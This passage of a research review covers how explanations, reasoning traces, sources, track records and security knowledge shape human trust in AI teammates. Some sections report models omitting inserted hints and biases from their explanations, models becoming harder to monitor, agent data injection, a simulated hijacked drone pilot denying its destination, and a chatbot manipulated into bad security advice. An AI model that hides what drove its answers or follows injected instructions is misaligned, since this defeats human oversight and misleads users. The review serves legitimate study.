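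The tone of the reasoning affected people's scrutiny but not their trust. When the reasoning used words such as "definitely" and "obviously", 40.5% of people reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. Average trust was 2.70 with both confident and neutral wording, so trust scores alone would not have revealed the drop in error reports.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a related experiment with about 6,400 decisions. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral or mildly persuasive explanation than when it gave only a prediction, but an extremely persuasive explanation did not increase this further. None of these styles changed people's accuracy.

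Park and her colleagues asked people directly about errors before asking about trust, which probably made them more alert than usual. Someone reading an AI teammate's reasoning at work would not be prompted this way and might notice even fewer flaws.

A second AI could check the reasoning instead, but it tends to miss the same things. The six models Park's team tested as checkers found 70% to 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the missing steps. Telling a checker to look specifically for missing steps raised detection to 90%, but the checker then also wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning.

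The layout of a trace may also matter. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions, some with a planted error, in six formats. One format was a plain series of steps, and another, Plan-and-Solve, set out a plan and then carried it out.

More participants preferred Plan-and-Solve (26%) than the plain steps (22%), but participants located only 57% of the errors planted in Plan-and-Solve solutions, compared with 96% in the plain steps. They also raised false alarms on 19% of sound Plan-and-Solve solutions, compared with 8% for the plain steps. Each participant judged only one solution per format, so the gap in false alarms may be a difference of about five people against two. The gap in locating errors is large enough to take more seriously.

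Plain steps can still be hard to follow when there are many of them. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants complained that long traces were repetitive and poorly organised, and that corrections and changes of direction made it hard to connect a conclusion with its premises. They often checked a step against evidence from outside the trace, by searching the web or using what they already knew.

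### What sources add

The most informative comparison of explanations and sources is Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They asked 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. With each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. Everyone saw right and wrong answers of each type.

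| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

The gap is negative in the first two rows because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The wrong answers were usually more plausible. Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, whereas sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones.

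Explanations also satisfied people's curiosity whether or not the AI was right. When the answer was wrong, 65% of people said they would ask a follow-up question after seeing the answer alone, but only 28% said so after seeing an explanation.

The best design depends on how accurate the AI is. Adding an explanation to sources led people to accept 6.5 more of every 100 right answers and 8.7 more of every 100 wrong ones. If people behaved the same way with a better model, adding explanations would lead to more good decisions than sources alone once the model was right more than 57% of the time. At 90% accuracy, people would accept about six more right answers and one more wrong answer per 100 answers. Sources alone would then be preferable only where a mistake would have very serious consequences.

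Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. People who did click got 37% of the questions right when the AI was wrong, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not click. Careful people may have been more likely to click, so the sources may not account for all of this difference. In an earlier session, where 16 people talked through their thinking with a researcher present, the click rate was 64%, compared with 26% in the online experiment.

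Contradictions in the explanations also helped people reject wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the model wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. A model that writes more coherently would remove this clue without necessarily being right more often.

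The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the links a language model supplies. Broken or irrelevant links might have made wrong answers look better supported.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which participants saw a claim, the AI's verdict and how certain the AI was. They could click to reveal two passages of evidence before deciding whether to rely on the verdict. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this experiment, reports that explanations did not increase over-reliance. Participants often commented that they used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. Access to evidence for checking an explanation may therefore matter more than the explanation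 itself.

Another approach is to tell people what is wrong with an answer. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed crowd workers pairs of answers, one based on good sources and the other on little or no relevant material. Workers said which they trusted more, first without explanations and then with them. An explanation might state that a response had "no traceable origin" or list topics it had left out. Workers favoured the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them.

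Every explanation was true, and the weaker answer's explanation stated its flaw. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to honest warnings, but not that a system can produce them, which would require it to detect when its answer is poor. The sample was also small, with 21 participants, six of whom supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. Even with the warnings, the better answer did not win in 45% of comparisons. Some workers preferred a clearer or more practical answer, and some thought sources unnecessary for questions of opinion.

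### When trust falls but behaviour stays the same

More detailed evidence can make people more cautious without changing what they do. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built PaperTrail, a tool that splits a language model's answers into separate claims and shows which claims the source papers support, which they do not, and what the answer left out. 26 NASA researchers and engineers tested it by editing drafts that a language model had written about Mars missions. Each person did one task with PaperTrail and another with an ordinary interface that linked to passages in the papers.

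Average trust in the language model was lower with PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7) than with the ordinary interface (4.22), a moderate difference (*d* = 0.44 standard deviations). The researchers measured reliance by how much of the original draft survived editing, on a scale where 1 means no changes. It averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

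People had about 20 minutes for each task and rated PaperTrail as harder to use. It may have raised their estimate of the model's error rate without making the errors easy enough to be worth correcting. The volunteers also had no stake in the draft about Mars, so they had little to lose by leaving it unchanged.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by counting edits, without checking whether the edits improved the text. Someone who deleted the one false sentence in a draft would therefore score as relying heavily on the AI, while someone who reworded the whole draft but left the error in would score as relying on it very little. The researchers also did not measure whether the lower level of trust was closer to what the model deserved. With only 26 people, after the exclusion of 12 others who had completed the study, they could also have missed a modest effect on editing.

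### What happens in ordinary conversations

Participants in experiments know that somebody is watching how they judge the AI. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked at how people respond to AI outside experiments. They analysed 489,283 exchanges with language models from two collections of conversations, one that users had shared publicly and one that users had agreed to give to researchers. Another model classified each user's next message as accepting the answer, asking for support ("What is your source?") or disputing it.

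When users engaged with a claim that could be checked, 28.7% of their replies questioned or disputed it. The share of answers they verified is unknown, because the records don't show whether a user opened a link or searched elsewhere. The records also don't show whether users were right to object. Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned or disputed about 70% or more of the answers.

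Many answers sounded well supported but gave users nothing to inspect. About 32% referred to research, experts or reports, but only 1.3% included a web address. The software that detected these references was right only about two-thirds of the time, but after correcting for this, answers with such references still outnumbered those with a web address by about 16 to 1. Some links may have been lost when the conversations were exported. Even so, the benefit that Kim and colleagues found from sources depends on people having sources to open, which seems to have been uncommon in these conversations.

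Biswas and Lin also compared answers with and without a visible reasoning trace. In the publicly shared conversations, traces were associated with relatively more disputes than requests for support, while the other collection showed the opposite pattern. The collections contain different models and users, and people who asked for difficult things may have received more reasoning, so the data do not show that traces caused either reaction. Still, they show that a laboratory result for one task and one model may not apply to another.

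### Whether the reasoning shown produced the answer

All of these experiments test what people do with the reasoning they see. Whether that reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer, is a separate question. A trace can contain sound reasoning even if the model reached its answer another way, and a faithful trace can be unsound because it accurately records a mistake.

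*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests whether a model's reasoning affects its answer by inserting text into the reasoning. The insertions changed the answers, so a trace can influence the output. But when the researchers asked the models to explain the changed answers, the models left out the inserted text in over 90% of the cases with extreme hints. The paper also cites earlier work in which models gave biased answers without mentioning the source of the bias, or corrected errors in their reasoning without acknowledging them.

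Many users assume that a model's explanations are faithful. In Kim and colleagues' think-aloud sessions, nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's responses included a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Three, all of whom knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea.

The exam experiment shows that this impression can be misleading. In 83% of cases, people said the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the actual traces. But a different model wrote those explanations after R1 had answered, so they could not have described how R1 reached its answer. People evidently judged the explanations by how clearly they justified the answer.

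Visible "thinking" can also affect trust when there is no correct answer. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed their habits or feelings with a chatbot that displayed emotionally supportive thoughts, thoughts that emphasised expertise, or no thoughts. Their trust in the chatbot and how empathetic they found it differed between the versions. This fits Liao and Sundar's account of transparency as a cue, since the displays were meant to shape users' impressions.

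How much an explanation's unfaithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants from it. A student who can follow a derivation line by line can use it to confirm an answer, however the model found it. But a manager reading an AI's reasons for recommending against a job applicant usually wants to know what led to the recommendation. If the applicant's surname influenced it and the explanation mentions only work experience, checking that experience won't reveal the problem. The manager could learn more by submitting the same application under a different surname and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

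A summary of a model's reasoning can omit a doubt that was in the reasoning trace. Sometimes there may be little reasoning to summarise. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Such a model can still write a clear explanation afterwards, which a person can check against sources, but the explanation is not a record of how the model reached its answer.

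## How strong is the link between explanation and trust across all studies?

Each experiment on explanations used its own task, AI and group of people, so no single experiment can show how strong the link between explanation and trust is in general. A meta-analysis combines many studies into one estimate and gives more weight to the more precise studies. Three recent meta-analyses cover different outcomes: how much people say they trust an AI, how often they make correct decisions with it, and how willing they are to accept it.

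### Explainability and reported trust

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) report an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust across 90 studies (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They selected these from 1,305 studies they found by searching three databases for papers from 2017 to 2024 that mention both "explainability" and "trust".

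The paper's abstract describes this correlation as moderate, but the paper's own scale classes anything from 0.1 to 0.3 as weak. Differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. If both followed a bell curve, about 56% of the people who found an AI more explainable than average would trust it more than average, compared with 44% of everyone else.

Results also vary widely around this average, and chance doesn't explain about 78% of the variation between studies. Based on the spread that Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4, depending on the setting. They don't analyse what makes it higher or lower, such as the type of explanation or how researchers measured trust. Their search would also have missed papers that use only the word "transparency", as many of the military display experiments do.

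A correlation cannot show that explanations cause trust. People who already trust an AI may find it easier to understand, or a general liking for it may raise both ratings. Even if explanations had no effect, a correlation of 0.45 between liking and each rating would produce a correlation of about 0.2 between the two ratings. Experiments that randomly assign explanations avoid this problem, but Atf and Lewis don't report separate results for them.

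A correlation also can't show whether people's trust is well placed. Suppose explanations worked perfectly, raising trust by one point when the AI was right and lowering it by one point when it was wrong. Average trust would rise by 0.4 points if the AI were right 70% of the time, and not at all if it were right half the time. A weak average effect on trust could therefore come from excellent explanations as well as useless ones. Atf and Lewis cite a similar argument by Cynthia Rudin and colleagues that an interpretable model helps people decide whether to trust it, and may lead them to distrust it.

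### Explanations and correct decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis from the University of Bamberg, examines accuracy rather than trust. It combines 33 studies in which people made decisions with two possible outcomes. One analysis, with 4,589 participants, compares people who had an AI's answers and explanations with people who had no help. The other, with 7,706 participants, compares people who had both answers and explanations with people who saw only the answers.

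People who saw an AI's answers with explanations did better than people without help by 0.52 standard deviations, so the average person with explanations would outperform about 70% of those without help. Their advantage over people who saw the AI's answers alone was only 0.09 standard deviations, enough to outperform about 54% of them. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the AI's answers.

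Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the risk that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted its result. Common problems were unclear random assignment and removing participants after the experiment had begun.

| Studies comparing explanations with the AI's answers alone | Gain in accuracy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.09 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 (not significant) |
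| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 (not significant) |

The figure of 0.28 is uncertain because it depends heavily on four of the 33 studies that had a high risk of bias. Without those four, the confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.15, so the average benefit could be zero and is unlikely to be large.

Haag also compared types of explanation. Explanations that show which information most influenced the AI's answer improved accuracy by 0.11 standard deviations, and those that show similar cases improved it by 0.07. Explanations of what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer had almost no effect (−0.02). The differences between the three types could easily be due to chance.

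Haag suggests that an explanation helps when it suits the task, whatever its type. In one medical imaging study, explanations of why the AI reached a particular answer took less effort to use and led to better performance than an overview of how the system worked. In an investment study, similar "why" explanations changed how much weight people gave to different facts, and sometimes made their decisions worse.

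The meta-analysis leaves out experiments in which each participant tried several versions of a system, as in Kim and colleagues' comparison of explanations and sources. It also covers only the three types of explanation above, so its results may not apply to the reasoning that language models write.

### Why trust can rise while decisions barely improve

A correlation of 0.196 corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between two equal groups, more than four times the gain in accuracy that Haag found. The comparison is rough because the two meta-analyses cover different studies, and Atf and Lewis may include many that did not compare groups. But there is reason to expect a larger effect on trust than on accuracy.

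Suppose explanations make people accept *d* more of every 100 answers, whether those answers are right or wrong. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the number of good decisions per 100 changes by

*dp* − *d*(1 − *p*) = *d*(2*p* − 1).

If people accept five more answers per 100 and the AI is right 70% of the time, they make only two more good decisions. If the AI is right half the time, they make no more good decisions than before, and if it is usually wrong, they make fewer.

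Such indiscriminate acceptance could account for all of Haag's average gain. If the standard deviation of participants' accuracy is about 10 percentage points, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations is roughly one more good decision per 100. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, people would gain that much by accepting two or three more answers per 100 without evaluating them.

Explanations may also have little room to help. In the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang, people with the same information as the AI agreed with it about 89% of the time without seeing its reasoning. An explanation could then help mainly by getting them to reject more of its wrong answers, which is harder than getting them to accept a right one.

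### Which features make people accept an AI

*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) studied a wider range of influences. It combined 287 results, from about 119,000 people, comparing people's responses to an AI and to a human doing the same job. Its measure, acceptance, covers both favourable attitudes and decisions to use the AI, so it mixes trust with reliance. On average, people accepted the AI slightly less than the human, by 0.15 standard deviations.

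The table shows how acceptance changes with each characteristic of the AI when the others stay the same.

| Characteristic of the AI | Change in acceptance (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| People see it as more capable than a human at the task | +0.48 |
| It handles general instead of specialised tasks | +0.28 |
| People can see what data it uses | +0.14 (borderline) |
| It is reliable, with few errors | −0.08 (not significant) |
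| People can see how it works | −0.26 (not significant) |
| It acts by itself instead of advising | −0.34 |
| It looks or talks like a human | −0.38 |

Capability has the largest positive effect. The effect of seeing how the AI works is very uncertain, because only seven of the 287 results involved an AI whose workings people could see. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.62 to +0.11, so this transparency might considerably reduce acceptance or slightly increase it.

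Reliability had no significant effect, perhaps because Li and colleagues entered capability as a separate variable, and people who believe an AI outperforms humans probably already believe that it makes few errors. Many of the studies also described an AI to people who had little chance to see how well it performed.

People are less willing to accept an AI that acts by itself than one that only gives advice, so experiments with AI advisers may overstate how readily people would accept an AI teammate. If so, better explanations might not make a teammate as accepted as an adviser, since people may object to losing control of a decision even when they understand it.

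### When more information lowers trust

Averages can also hide people who respond in opposite ways. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) reported an experiment with 103 people taking an online course. They had graded each other's essays, and an algorithm had adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders.

Some learners saw only their final grade. Others also read an explanation of how the algorithm adjusted grades for bias and accuracy. A third group saw this explanation, each grade they had received, and how the algorithm had changed it. Everyone then answered four questions, which Kizilcec combined into a trust score from 0 to 6. The learners had also graded their own essays, and Kizilcec counted them as disappointed if they had expected a grade more than two points higher than the one they received.

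| What learners saw | Trust among disappointed learners | Trust among the others |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The amount of information had no significant effect on trust overall. The gap in trust between disappointed learners and the others was 1.16 points when they saw only the grade. It disappeared when they read the explanation and returned when they saw the individual grades. Kizilcec concludes that interfaces should provide some transparency but not too much.

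The explanation closed the gap partly by lowering trust among satisfied learners. Disappointed learners trusted the system 0.70 points more when they read the explanation, while satisfied learners trusted it 0.48 points less. The drop among satisfied learners may be due to chance, since each figure in the table comes from a small group.

The trust score is also questionable because one of its four questions asked how well learners understood the grading, so an explanation could raise the score just by informing them. Learners reported less understanding when they also saw the individual grades, which suggests that these confused them. The individual grades may also have given them a good reason for distrust, since someone who learns that their graders disagreed widely should probably have less confidence in the result.

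A curve is hard to draw from this experiment because the third version contained a different kind of information, not just more of it. *Balancing AI transparency* (2025) tested whether transparency has a non-linear relationship with people's intention to use an AI, in an online experiment with 491 participants, and challenges the assumption that more transparency always increases adoption. *The Transparency Paradox* cites a 2025 study by Ngo and colleagues, possibly the same experiment, in which too much transparency overloaded people and made them less likely to adopt an AI. Both findings concern use rather than trust.

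*Employees' Appraisals and Trust of Artificial Intelligences' Transparency and Opacity* cites other, earlier studies in which trust rose with transparency, did not change, or rose and then fell. *Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making Transparency and Employees' Trust* offers a reason for these mixed results. Employees who saw an AI's decisions as more transparent thought the AI was more effective, which raised their trust, but they also felt more discomfort, which lowered it. If each extra detail adds less to people's sense that the AI is effective while their discomfort keeps growing, trust will rise at first and then fall.

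Giving people the information they want may lower their trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), detailed statements about how journalists had used AI reduced readers' trust in news, even though these statements came closer to what readers expected from a transparent publisher. Not every disclosure reduced trust. The statements described how people had used AI, not how the AI works, so the result may not carry over to AI teammates.

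### From opposition to loafing

Whether more trust is better depends on how much people trusted the AI to begin with. *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence* (Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) describes a range of attitudes from opposition, which is extreme distrust of AI, to loafing, in which people go along with the AI and stop paying attention. The ideal lies between the two, where people accept help but stay alert to errors.

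A convincing explanation of how a drone works might lead two operators to trust it more, one who ignores nearly every building it marks and another who sends rescuers to all of them. The first would then find more hostages, but the second would be even less likely to notice a mistake. A study that averaged their trust scores would count both increases as benefits.

People who are loafing may not take in an explanation. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, suggest that people may follow an AI because they are reluctant to think through its recommendations and explanations. These people need a reason to examine the AI's answers, and a longer explanation makes that more work. Zerilli and colleagues argue that telling people how confident an AI is and how well it has performed may do more to keep them alert than explaining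 its decisions.

### Experience compared with explanation

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on how people learn from an AI's record. Participants answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for on each question. It argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions, and always disagreed with the participant on the fifth.

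In the first experiment, people learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, 95% adopted the assistant's answer if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, people never learned the correct answers, and the corresponding figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. They thought the always-wrong assistant made more mistakes than the always-right one, but they followed both about equally often.

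The fifth question in these experiments was one that people felt unsure about. The third experiment, with 420 participants, was a harder test. Its fifth question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant was always wrong about it. Some people talked with the assistant, and others saw only a hint stating its answer. The researchers randomly chose who got feedback.

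| How people received advice | Gave up their correct answer, assistant previously always right | Gave up their correct answer, assistant previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

People could tell a good assistant from a bad one only when they received feedback. Without it, the 10-point difference between the two assistants in conversation was not statistically significant. Across all conditions, 42% of people gave up a correct answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint, so the assistant's arguments for a wrong answer, which are a kind of explanation, did considerable harm.

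A good record can also do harm, since the people who had seen the assistant succeed four times were the most likely to accept its wrong answer. Accepting it may have been reasonable. Each person had been confident about the first four questions but wrong about two of them, so the feedback showed that their own confidence was a poor guide and that the assistant's answers were reliable. Even well-calibrated trust will sometimes lead people to accept an error, because a record shows how often an AI is wrong but not when. The AI's reasons can help people tell when it is wrong, as they did in Hussein and colleagues' drone-swarm experiment.

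In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either a language model or another participant, and everyone received feedback. On the fifth question, people adopted the model's answer 90% of the time after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Human advisers were much more persuasive when arguing for a true answer (65%) than a false one (33%). The gap was smaller for the model (78% and 63%), though the difference between the two gaps may also be due to chance. If the gaps do differ, a model's persuasiveness is a weaker sign that its answer is right than a human's is.

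Jones and colleagues also found that trust usually started high and fell when people saw mistakes, rather than growing as the assistant performed well. Telling people early that an AI has made errors may therefore matter more than reassuring them that it is reliable. But outside a laboratory, people may not learn for years whether career or medical advice was good, or may never find out.

Feedback is quick in a trivia game. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced players working with AI teammates. They formed nine teams and chose from 16 AI agents, which they knew only by nicknames. On some questions, an AI could answer for the team without asking, and a wrong answer lost the team points. Players could prevent this by muting the AI. In one match, an AI was given a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with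 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and its teammates immediately asked to mute it.

An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team would mute it. Eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have without muting, and these eight gained 79% of what someone with perfect foresight could have gained. But 73% of the muting decisions came too late. Those that came too early were early by an average of almost ten questions in a game of twenty, which suggests that a few early errors could make teams lose more trust in an AI than they should.

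On other questions, a team gave its own answer, saw two AI teammates' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then made a final decision. One of the researchers, an experienced trivia player, watched recordings of the matches and noted the reasons teams gave for revising their answers.

| Reason for the revision | Share of revisions |
|---|---|
| The AIs agreed with each other | 54.8% |
| The players' own knowledge | 35.0% |
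| An AI's explanation | 4.4% |
| An AI's confidence score | 2.2% |
| An AI's reputation | 2.0% |
| No clear reason | 1.5% |

Explanations may have mattered more than this suggests, because reading one could remind players of something they then described as their own knowledge. Every team saw explanations, so the study cannot show how teams would have done without them. The researchers also did not vary the explanations at random, so the AI may have explained itself better when the question was easier.

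When teams relied on the AIs' confidence scores to revise an answer, they were right only 52.3% of the time. The AIs came from different developers, so 90% from one might mean less than 80% from another. Showing people how confident an AI is, as Zerilli and colleagues suggest, can therefore work only if the scores are accurate and mean the same thing for every AI on the team.

Players also tended to look for the wrong things in explanations. Answers were more likely to be correct when their explanations showed a good understanding of the question and reasoned coherently, but players were more likely to choose answers whose explanations contained quotations or repeated the question's wording. Answers whose explanations pointed to specific evidence in the question were more likely both to be correct and to be chosen. In one match, a team dropped its own answer, which one AI had supported with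 95% confidence, and correctly switched to the answer of another AI that was only 80% confident but cited the question's text.

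## Does knowing about an AI's security change how far people trust it?

The trivia players decided which AIs to mute by watching their recent answers. Past answers are a useful guide only while an AI stays the same, and an attacker can change it overnight. So people may also need to know how secure an AI teammate is, meaning how well its makers and owners protect the data it works from, the instructions it follows, and control over what it does.

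An attacker might feed false positions into a rescue drone's data, slip an order into its instructions that seems to come from its operator, or take over its controls and fly it. AI agents that read emails and web pages are especially exposed, because strangers write much of that text. Choi, Kim and Kang (2026) tested off-the-shelf models and agents in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* and concluded that current agents do not keep trusted data apart from untrusted data.

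### How a hijacked AI differs from a faulty one

An attacker can choose which errors an AI makes, so an attack can do more damage than a fault that causes the same number of errors. Suppose an AI checks 1,000 invoices, of which 990 are for $100 and ten are for $10,000. If a fault makes it wrongly approve ten invoices at random, the company loses about $2,000 on average. If an attacker makes it wrongly approve the ten largest, the company loses $100,000. The AI is right 99% of the time in both cases, so someone who trusted it based only on its accuracy would trust it equally in both.

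An attacker could falsify reports of how well a system performs, as well as keep a hijacked drone's "secure" light green. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, which proposes computer models of how operators respond to such attacks, describes an attacker who makes a tool less accurate while its display still shows the old accuracy. Many attacks in a short time might quickly destroy an operator's trust, while occasional ones might slowly create doubt. In that case the attacker benefits from too little trust, because people stop using a good tool.

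### Drone crews with a hijacked pilot

*Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) describes an Arizona State University study of 22 crews flying a simulated drone. Each crew had two human members, a navigator who planned the route and a photographer who took pictures of targets. Both believed their pilot was an AI, but it was an experimenter using a restricted vocabulary. Each crew flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes, in two sessions a week or two apart.

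The researchers introduced three kinds of trouble: display failures, mistakes by the AI pilot, which misunderstood messages or failed to anticipate what the crew needed, and a simulated attack. In the last ten minutes of the final mission, the attacker hijacked the pilot, and the drone headed for enemy territory while the pilot denied that it was going there. A crew overcame the attack if either person noticed it and reported it by chat. This should not have been too hard, because the navigator had been taught which waypoint was forbidden and what to do if the drone approached it.

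Even so, crews handled the hijacking worse than the display failures or the AI's ordinary mistakes. One crew overcame all three problems in the final mission, and everyone in it communicated often during each. A weaker crew fixed only the display failure. Its members communicated less during the other two problems, and the photographer may not have known anything was wrong during the hijacking.

The final mission also had the heaviest workload, so crews may have missed the hijacking partly because they were busy. Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, left the attack out of their analysis because it happened only once, but found that crews recovered better from display failures than from the AI's failures. They suggest that the AI's abnormal behaviour was less obvious and took longer to identify, and that crews may have trusted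 the AI too much and themselves too little. Both reasons would apply even more strongly to an AI pilot that gives a false destination.

Crew members filled in a trust questionnaire after the fourth and tenth missions. Their trust in the AI pilot fell between the two, whether their crew performed well or badly, and the worst-performing crews trusted it least. McNeese and colleagues cannot attribute the fall to the hijacking, since crews had also dealt with ordinary failures between the questionnaires. A crew that never noticed the attack also had no reason to trust the pilot less because of it.

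*Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* (Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, 2021) reports a follow-up with 30 crews. People rated their trust after a mission without failures and again after four missions with six types of failure, including a hijacking. Trust in the AI fell. The paper concludes that trust between the human members tended to rise, but its results section reports that navigators trusted photographers more in the mission without failures.

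Navigators also volunteered more information to the AI pilot once things started going wrong, even though they trusted it less. They did so because the crew could not photograph anything unless the pilot had the right information. Unlike people who receive advice and can ignore it, people who share a task with an AI may have to keep working with it even if they distrust it.

### Drivers and airline pilots under attack

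Users can also learn of an attack from the attack itself, as with ransomware. Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, recruited 38 people to ride in a simulated self-driving car while doing a word-search puzzle, and 37 completed the study. On one trip, the turn signals failed without warning to appear on the car's screens as it overtook another vehicle. On another, a message addressed the driver by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin to protect their personal data. A third trip had no failure. Drivers could take over whenever they liked, and the car drove equally well on every trip.

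| | No failure | Missing turn signals | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who took over | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Drivers who went back to the puzzle | Not compared | 32 | 24 |

The difference between six and nine takeovers could easily be due to chance, but significantly fewer drivers went back to the puzzle after the ransomware. Yet average trust scores on the questionnaires did not differ significantly between the three trips, and general trust in automation was no lower after the study than before. Drivers may have kept much the same opinion of the car while deciding to watch it more closely. After both failures, however, drivers who took over reported less trust than those who didn't.

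About three-quarters of drivers let the car keep driving itself after the ransomware appeared. This was the right choice in hindsight, but they had no way of knowing whether an attacker who controlled the screen could also control the steering. Taking over was also risky, and one driver crashed four seconds after the message appeared. A useful warning would have shown drivers which parts of the car the attack affected.

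Six drivers took over when the turn signals disappeared, but only one said they had noticed the missing signals. The others may have been reacting to the traffic rather than the failure, since the car was overtaking at the time.

Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018), in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that pilots under attack had a heavier workload and trusted the system less than pilots who were not. They also looked less at their basic flying instruments and performed worse. An attack can therefore do harm by drawing people's attention away from equipment that still works. A warning about a possible attack seemed to reduce several of these effects.

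In another simulator study, reported by AIN (2020), an aviation news service, researchers led by the University of Oxford exposed 30 Airbus A320 pilots to attacks on three safety systems, which warn of other aircraft, warn of the ground, and guide landings. All three attacks caused disruption, including missed approaches, avoidance manoeuvres and diversions, and increased the pilots' workload and distrust. Some of this distrust was appropriate, since the systems were giving false information. But a pilot who learns to ignore collision warnings is in more danger when one is real.

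### Following advice that people distrust

People in these simulators could see where they were flying or driving, but someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject has much less to check its answers against. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked 15 people who were not security professionals to set up a work laptop with help from a company chatbot. The five tasks included choosing a password and setting the screen lock. The chatbot gave sound advice on the first three. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a version they had trained to give bad advice, such as recommending a password of three or four characters.

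After each task, people rated how trustworthy the instructions were. The researchers classified most of these ratings as trust or distrust.

| | Sound chatbot | Manipulated chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 34 (81%) | 11 (39%) |
| Distrusted | 8 (19%) | 17 (61%) |

Trust fell by half, but eight of the 15 people followed all the bad advice and another four followed some of it. One participant who configured the firewall as instructed wrote, "I have little confidence in their correctness". Some said they did not know what else to do. They had no internet access, so they could rely only on the chatbot's advice or their own knowledge.

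The gap between trust and behaviour may be even larger than the gap in these figures. The researchers classified ratings at the middle of the five-point trust scale partly by whether the person had followed the advice, which makes the two measures agree more than they would if trust were based on ratings alone.

People distrusted the chatbot most when its advice contradicted something they already knew. Five of six people distrusted the manipulated chatbot's suggestion to switch off the screen lock, while four of six trusted its advice to run several antivirus programs at once, which sounds cautious but is a mistake. But distrust did not always mean that people had detected the manipulation. Five of eight also distrusted the unmanipulated chatbot's advice on screen locks, because it had made up reasons for leaving the screen unlocked for a long time.

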